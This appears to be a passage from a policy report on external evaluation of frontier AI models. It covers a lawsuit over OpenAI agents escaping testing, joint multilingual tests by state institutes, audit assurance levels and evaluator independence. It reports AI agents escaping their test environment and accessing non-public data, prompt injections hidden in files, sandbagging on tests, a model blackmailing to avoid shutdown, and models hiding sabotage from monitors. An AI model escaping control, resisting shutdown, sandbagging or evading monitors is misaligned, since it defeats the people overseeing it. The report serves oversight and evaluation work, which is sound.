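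California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's reports to his office of losing control of agents during testing, and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

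OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report on the attack and the company's stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fact that competitors face the same problem may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knew how to prevent such an attack, but it does not show that the company took reasonable care. No court has ruled on the allegations.

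California has had trouble getting information from OpenAI even with legal powers. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.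 If the case continues, the state can ask the judge to order the company to hand over more.

An earlier audit might have made this dispute easier to settle. An auditor of the kind Illinois requires would have compared OpenAI's internal testing with its published promises and signed a report that a court could use to establish what managers knew. The auditor might also have found the weak monitoring before July. But OpenAI's agents began using the message boards in May, so an annual audit that ended in April would have missed that activity.

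California's suit against OpenAI could lead to stronger remedies than the Illinois law offers. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties may matter less. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

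## Joint tests by national AI institutes

Most of the countries that backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement have no frontier developer of their own to send evaluators to, but they can still promote external evaluation by testing open-weight models and checking how foreign products behave in local languages. They can also pool staff and methods with other governments, and perhaps one day rely on tests they could not run alone. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through a network of state AI institutes, which has published three joint tests.

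### The network and its members

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build such a network. They wanted their testing methods to be compatible and planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate".

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists as members Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but are represented only through the Commission. Fourteen of the countries that promised at Seoul to promote external evaluations are not represented even indirectly, including India, Chile, Nigeria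 and the United Arab Emirates.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. The American institute remained a member, but NIST (2026) wrote that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

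The network has no power over developers, and none of its three published exercises tested a model before release. Their purpose was to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get the same result.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They described the work in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They chose public tests on which strong models already scored near the maximum, because they wanted to compare testing methods and did not expect to learn much about the model.

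One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. The American institute recorded a score of 96.4 per cent, the British institute 94.8 and Singapore's, at first, 89.9. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight examples. After exchanging code and logs, the teams traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong. Once Singapore had fixed its settings, its score rose to 96.2.

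The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. Here the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Instructions to the model | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with a request to reason step by step | 82.7 |

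Suppose a government let hospitals use only models that scored at least 80. Llama would qualify on the American score and fail on the British and Singaporean scores, although it was the same model answering the same questions. The difference came from the prompts, not from a mistake by any of the testers. The Americans had spent extra time finding a prompt that brought out the model's best performance, while the others had given it simple instructions.

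If the test measured a dangerous skill, a country that accepted the lower British score would underestimate what a determined user could get from the model. So before one government relies on another's result, it needs to know whether the evaluators were trying to measure typical or best performance, and the two governments need to agree on the settings.

The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

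### Safeguards in ten languages

In the first half of 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The English test set had 699 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The institutes translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some of the translations were incomplete.

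Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, including widely used ones like Japanese and Mandarin, but results stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model might warn that a request was harmful and then give part of the harmful instructions. A reviewer who read only the first sentence of such a response could have marked it as a refusal.

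Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute had people check the answers in languages they knew. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing set-ups. The main results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers, so small differences between languages may mean little.

Countries without a frontier developer can contribute usefully to this work because they have the native speakers it needs. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next, though the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded American representatives at the network's meeting in July 2025.

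### Agents, tools and faulty machines

The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking.

For the first part, Singapore gave two models simulated tools and tested them on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a false identity. In others the request was innocent, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23 per cent.

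These scores reflect competence as well as safety. Canada's institute found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless. It concluded that this was because the models were worse at using tools in Farsi, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Scores also depended on whether a person or an AI judge did the grading. Human graders disagreed with one AI judge on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 per cent. When an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, human graders marked it as a failure, while an AI judge sometimes passed it. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would fix the scores in every language.

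In the second part, Britain's AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models on 119 hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. The models normally had ten attempts at each challenge.

- **Attempts.** On the easier set of challenges, each model both succeeded and failed at about half the tasks over its ten attempts. If a model solves a task 30 per cent of the time, its average score on that task is 30 per cent. But it has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so the score depends on which of the two the evaluators report.
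- **Tools and prompts.** Taking away one tool or rewording the prompt had no clear effect overall. Agents that lost one programming tool often found a way to do the same work with another.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set by about 39 per cent and had little effect on the other. South Korea's institute had varied the same setting in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant difference.
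- **Faulty tests.** One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py". This caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The written account contains an error that shows why institutes need to see one another's data. The detailed analysis says high temperatures hurt Model E, and the figures support this, but the closing summary says it was Model F.

### What the members have agreed to fix

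In July 2026 the members of NAAIMES met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They advise evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the temperature, how much reasoning the model may do, and whether its safeguards are on. When evaluators compare models, they should always use the same graders and scoring rules. They can use different prompts if the aim is to find the best each model can do, but they should refine those prompts on one set of questions and report scores from another.

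With these records, a second institute could rerun a test or at least work out why its own score differed. But the guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of knowledge and skill. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, what models tend to do unasked, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and it largely excludes agents. The excluded tests are the most informative about the severe risks in the Seoul statement. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

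The institutes also have not agreed on how much to share with one another. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks. Withholding this data is sensible, but it makes the most important results the hardest to repeat.

### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japan relies on guidance and cooperation. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy under the AI law that parliament passed in 2025, but the law has no fines and does not require outside tests.

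Singapore concentrates on AI products in use. In *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, Singapore AISI argues that tests should reflect a product's purpose and its real users. For example, a bank's chatbot may leak account details because of how the bank connected it to customer records, which a test of the underlying model would miss. Singapore also organised a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models and found more than 1,000, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Neither kind of test would show much about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

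South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies special safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as in California and Illinois. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to handle safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. They can do this with their own staff. Companies that offer AI for "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices, are required only to make an effort to get it checked or certified beforehand. The ministry can demand documents and inspect a company it suspects of breaking the law, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

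### China

China is not a member of the network, but it has compulsory checks of its own. Before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register the service. The company can test the model itself or hire someone to do it, and officials also put questions to models directly. Much of this testing checks for content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the government. The officials' tests are external evaluation, but the risks that ministers listed at Seoul are not their main focus. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not the test results.

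The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangerous biological and cyber skills, though it also develops its own models. Many Chinese models have public weights, so foreign governments can test them without permission. The American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Neither government appears to have said that the dialogue will cover model evaluation, or that either would accept the other's results.

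### One test for many countries, or a test in each

Under mutual recognition, a government would accept another's evaluation instead of repeating it. If all ten members of the network tested a model separately for four severe risks, its developer would face 40 evaluations instead of four. That would take up scarce evaluators and expose confidential information about the model to more people. Kenya is unlikely to run its own test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, so a foreign result may be the only one it can get.

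Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, governments accept one another's laboratory data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and is subject to inspection. Each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough to sell. AI institutes could likewise accept another country's measurements without accepting its view of what risk is tolerable.

However, governments can accept another institute's result only if it is available to them. The American institute no longer publishes its assessments, and tests that use classified weapons knowledge may produce a conclusion that other governments cannot check. A government may also be reluctant to publicise a danger in a model that one of its own companies sells abroad.

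A valid test result in one country may not apply in another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. A fraud test built around American bank transfers could miss scams that use Kenyan mobile money. Even within one country, it is "very difficult" to generalize results far beyond the test conditions, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

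Separate tests also protect against shared mistakes. If two institutes work independently and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous skill, both will miss it one time in 25. But if the second reuses the first one's prompts and software, it will probably miss much of what the first missed. Any institute that copied the task with the wrong file name would have copied the error. Models can also learn widely shared tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests for this reason, though his company has an interest because it develops them.

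When institutes use the same test settings, their scores are easier to compare, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes. They can reduce this problem by first running a test with identical settings, to check that their scores match, and then each trying its own methods. Mutual recognition of results already looks practical for simple automated tests if the institutes share their logs. For tests involving weapons and cyberattacks, a country without its own specialists would be safer relying on two institutes that had worked separately, and it could add its own tests in local languages.

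## Proposed standards for evaluators

More governments are asking for external evaluations, but none has yet settled what makes one credible. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice defines independence and California regulates auditors' conflicts of interest, but neither specifies how much evidence an evaluator needs before reaching a conclusion. Governor Newsom asked experts to advise him by November 2026 on whether California should set standards for an adequate audit. Researchers, evaluators and developers have made their own proposals.

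### What counts as an audit

The most detailed proposal, from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, is much more demanding than the White House Accord. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must do both using "deep, secure access to non-public information". A test of the public product would therefore not be an audit, however good it was.

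They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. This can happen in four ways:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved public model while a riskier one runs inside the company.
- The company relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of actions.
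- The public product is secure but the weights are not.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the first of these, since the main model involved was an internal prototype.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, much as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

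| Level | Time | Typical access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
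| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on hardware, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-1 as already achievable and AAL-2 as likely to be achievable by the middle of the year. It adds that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 if investment begins soon. METR's work inside Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. AISI has sometimes had only a few days with a model, which falls short even of AAL-1.

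### One claim at each level

If a developer claims that "this model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon", evaluators first have to establish what the claim means. A student might benefit from help that is useless to a trained virologist, and "meaningful" implies a comparison with what people can already find in textbooks or online. The Seoul ministers also wanted to know what a model could do without its safeguards. So evaluators might ask whether a biology graduate would get further with the unprotected model than with an internet search.

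At AAL-1, evaluators spend three weeks putting their own questions to the model, and a few specialists try to get its help with the hardest steps. If they find nothing, they can write: "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that this version gives meaningful help." They have to take the company's word that customers will get the same version. They could also miss an ability that takes long and skilful prompting to bring out.

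With several months at AAL-2, evaluators can rerun some of the company's biology tests to check that it reported the results fairly. They can examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They can also compare statistical patterns in the tested model's output with those in the public model's output. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's results, found no sign of sandbagging, and confirmed that the model on sale is the one they tested. But a company determined to deceive them could still hide a more dangerous model.

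AAL-3 makes such a model much harder to hide, because the evaluators can account for the company's computing power and would probably notice a large secret training run. They can also retrain the model on biological data to see what a well-resourced group could get it to do. They could then report on the whole company: "None of the models it has trained above the agreed size gave meaningful help in our tests." This conclusion would depend on the monitoring equipment working properly and would lapse automatically after a material change.

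At AAL-4, the evaluators could reach the same conclusion even if they assumed the company was trying to cheat. They would inspect hardware without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

Evaluators cannot honestly conclude at any of these levels that a model is incapable of a task. The levels mainly describe how much an auditor has to trust the company, and less how good the tests are. If the biology questions measure textbook knowledge, but the main obstacle to making a weapon is skilled laboratory work, an AAL-4 audit would give high confidence in a result that has little bearing on whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

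### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

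- No frontier AI company may own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it.
- The evaluator may not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings, and needs funding that will continue if they are unflattering.
- The evaluator has full editorial control. A company may request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
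- Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, and encourages them to explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The letter does not rule out a fee from the developer, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the developer, even when its current fee is fixed.

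The condition on having several evaluators is unusual, since both the White House Accord and the Illinois law require only one auditor. If two evaluators publish different conclusions from similar evidence, readers learn that the question is still open, which they might not realize from a single confident report. The condition on private conversations would also change current practice, since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

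### AEF-1 and its gaps

The Forum had already issued a formal standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. AEF-1 bars the company whose system is being tested from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the fullest criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He points out that the checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or is negotiating a job there could truthfully answer no.

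This happened when METR reviewed how fast Anthropic was developing its AI. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no. METR does not seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for them. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers job talks, but a specific question would leave less to each evaluator's judgement, and other fields already use one. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

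AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The September letter is stricter because it excludes ownership by any frontier company, though a small stake might not count.

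A few more questions would easily fix these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because no disclosure form can stop an evaluator from worrying whether the company will invite it back.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers in this industry body use outsiders. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test how robust those results are, and supplement the developer's own work by designing a specialised test or providing extra staff in a busy period.

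The report gives more practical advice on checking a developer's tests than the evaluators' letter does. It recommends that outsiders repeat tests with results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. They should ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology, and whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. They should also follow the reasoning from each result to the decision to release a model.

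Both forums want evaluators to have expertise and independent judgement, and neither thinks outsiders can replace a developer's own safety work. They disagree on the following points.

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|
| **When outsiders are needed** | Where appropriate, at the times and depths most likely to give useful results | At every frontier company |
| **What they assess** | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Also training, deployment, oversight and serious incidents |
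| **How much access they get** | Depends on the model, the setting, the assessor and the risk | As much as senior employees doing comparable work |
| **Whether they can also work for the developer** | Yes, to supplement its own assessments | No other significant commercial business |

Leaving the timing to developers could spare scarce evaluators from spending time on small models far from any danger threshold. But it also relies on developers to recognise which of their models are dangerous, and OpenAI did not foresee what its prototype would do in July 2026.

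The disagreement over whether evaluators may do other work for developers matters more for credibility. An evaluator hired to design a developer's biology test cannot give an independent opinion of that test. Such help is useful, but the developer should not count it as an outside check.

The developers' report dates from August 2025, before the year's serious incidents, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to go further than it proposes. Its approach could still influence official standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST, the American standards agency, to draw on practices like those in the report when it writes a standard for testing and evaluating AI.

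### When the developer pays

"To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, as Illinois will require. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and funding can grow with demand. But the evaluator then depends on the company it judges, a conflict of interest that California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised with Jefferson Public Radio.

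*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) explains why conflicts of interest are serious in this field. Many evaluators are small and could come to rely on one client. Some of their staff come from AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they assess. Research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias auditors towards the conclusions managers want, even without fraud.

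The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. This was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a limit on the firm's dependence on any one client would not have caught the problem. But Enron was the largest client of the Houston office that audited it, and the partners there had a lot to lose if it left. An AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so it depends far more on each one than Andersen did.

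Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay their auditors, which Congress evidently thought was tolerable if the auditors had no other business with those companies to protect and someone checked their work.

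AI evaluation has no comparable inspector. Brundage and colleagues want governments to support an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would allow developers to pay for AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits but not for AAL-3.

### Donations, pooled funds and taxes

Philanthropic funding removes the need for direct payment from AI companies, which METR already refuses for its independent assessments, but donors have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes close links between the AI Evaluator Forum's members, the AI industry and effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. He objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

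Donors might prefer a reassuring result if they own shares in a developer, or an alarming one if they fear a catastrophe. Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators could face pressure from donors, but not that any donor has changed a finding. METR's report that Anthropic had doubled its pace of development was awkward for the company, which is some evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of independence from donors, since any who worry about rapid progress may have welcomed the report.

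Donations are also unpredictable, and Koivula and Tlaie think they cannot support enough evaluators. They propose a common fund, to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that $10 million would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. No evaluator could stay with one company beyond a set period.

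They cite the origins of TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The owners had a strong incentive to support strict inspection, because an explosion could kill their own workers and destroy their factories. AI developers would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they might be less willing to pay for inspectors who find problems.

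An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports separating auditors from their clients. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories also cut their pollution. Because the economists changed several things at once, the result does not show how much of the effect was due to the source of payment. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than a claim about what an AI model might do.

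A company unhappy with its evaluator could also threaten to stop contributing to a voluntary fund, which would remove a fifth or more of the money if only five companies contributed. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though a legislature would have to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle both accreditation and funding, and says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators that companies choose. This is an overstatement, since AISI and its American counterpart also test models, but it is true of most private evaluation.

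Governments can also pay directly, as Britain and the United States do for their institutes. But a state institute's funding and freedom to publish depend on politicians, as the American centre has found. Even if the centre did nothing else, its $10 million budget would cover only about ten AAL-2 audits a year.

A levy run by a body independent of government and industry seems best in theory, because developers could not choose the evaluators or cut off their funding. Developers would still control evaluators' access unless the law required them to grant it.

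### What tests cannot yet show

Evaluators with secure funding and full access would still have weak methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She said results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

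Rare failures are difficult to find. If evaluators send 300 dangerous requests to a model that complies with 1 per cent of them on average, it will still refuse all 300 in about one test in twenty. A model that complies with one in 10,000 would refuse all 300 in 97 per cent of tests, yet would give dangerous help about 100 times in a million such requests. These figures assume that real requests resemble those in the test, and an attacker would look for ones that do not.

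Evaluators can also make a danger look more common than it is. In July 2025 AISI criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. It compared them to 1970s research that exaggerated chimpanzees' ability to use sign language. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model access to emails showing that a fictional employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. They blocked its other options until it resorted to blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said it was important to educate people about what the risks look like. The experiment showed that such behaviour was possible, but gave little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

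Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that recognise tests. With access to a model's internals, evaluators can look for signs that it has recognised a test, suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. This method is promising, but evaluators cannot yet be sure they have found every sign.

Evaluators with access can collect evidence, but they also need a sound way to interpret it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Suppose an evaluator searches a million of a company's records for sabotage by its models and finds none. This result means little unless the evaluator knows how reliably the search detects sabotage. The evaluator can test this by hiding 50 invented cases among the records. If the search finds 45 of them, the clean result is fairly reassuring. If it finds five,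 the search would probably miss most real cases too. Even a good score could mislead, because a capable model might hide its sabotage better than the evaluator hid the invented cases.

A standard could require evaluators to carry out this kind of check, set their criteria before they see the results, report failed attempts as well as successful ones, and disclose conflicts of interest. It could also bar them from writing that a model "cannot" do something when it only failed to do so in their tests. The state institutes' network, NAAIMES (2026), left the interpretation of results out of its guidance, so there is no agreed international rule on such wording.

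More research is needed to develop a biology test that predicts success in a real laboratory, or a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions. No standard can supply these. Governments could adopt rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and wording now, since these will stay useful longer than today's tests, and leave the choice of tests open to revision.

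## How to check whether the promises are kept

Showing that a government has kept its Seoul promise requires evidence that an external evaluation took place, that it was sound, and that the government helped bring it about. Each point needs different evidence, because a developer can prove that outsiders tested its model without proving that they tested it well, and a charity may run a good test without any government's help.

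| What to verify | Evidence that would show it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation took place | The evaluator's name, the model version and the dates, confirmed by the evaluator as well as the developer | Researchers, journalists and campaign groups if the parties publish these details; otherwise regulators and auditors |
| The evaluation was sound | Methods, access, time, failed attempts and conflicts of interest, and ideally logs that let a second team repeat the test | Specialists who can see the records, such as another evaluator or a regulator's experts |
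| The government did its part | Laws, budgets, agreements with developers, a list of models tested, and records of what officials did with the findings | Parliaments, state audit offices, courts, and anyone who uses freedom-of-information laws |

Outsiders usually learn about an evaluation from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards and found that developers had done 68 per cent of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

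A system card is also the developer's own account, so it helps if the evaluator confirms it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations and marks which ones it did in partnership with a developer. Only three of the 15 entries since March 2023 had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models with public weights. By contrast, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account.

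It is harder to tell whether a test was sound. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits are effective only if the evaluations behind them are rigorous and inform decisions, and a reader can rarely judge either from a published score. Methods also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Even a careful test of that kind could reveal little about an agent that works alone for hours. No government requires evaluators to state the kind of assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

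### No reporting duty for the Seoul governments

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit did not provide for any reporting or review of their own actions on external evaluations, and neither does the Seoul Declaration or the Statement of Intent. The ministers resolved to support further scientific reports on AI risk, but those reports survey the evidence about the technology rather than each signatory's conduct.

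Governments have accepted more scrutiny under the Paris climate agreement, where countries report on their progress every two years and technical experts review the reports. An equivalent Seoul report could be very short. Each government would list the frontier models developed in its jurisdiction, who evaluated them externally, and which results are public. In 2024, most of the 27 countries could have answered in one line because they had no frontier developer.

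Without such reports, anyone checking the promise has to use sources designed for other purposes. Most of these track companies, so they can show whether evaluations happen but reveal little about what governments did.

### The OECD's reports from companies

The closest thing to an international reporting system comes from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find ways to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

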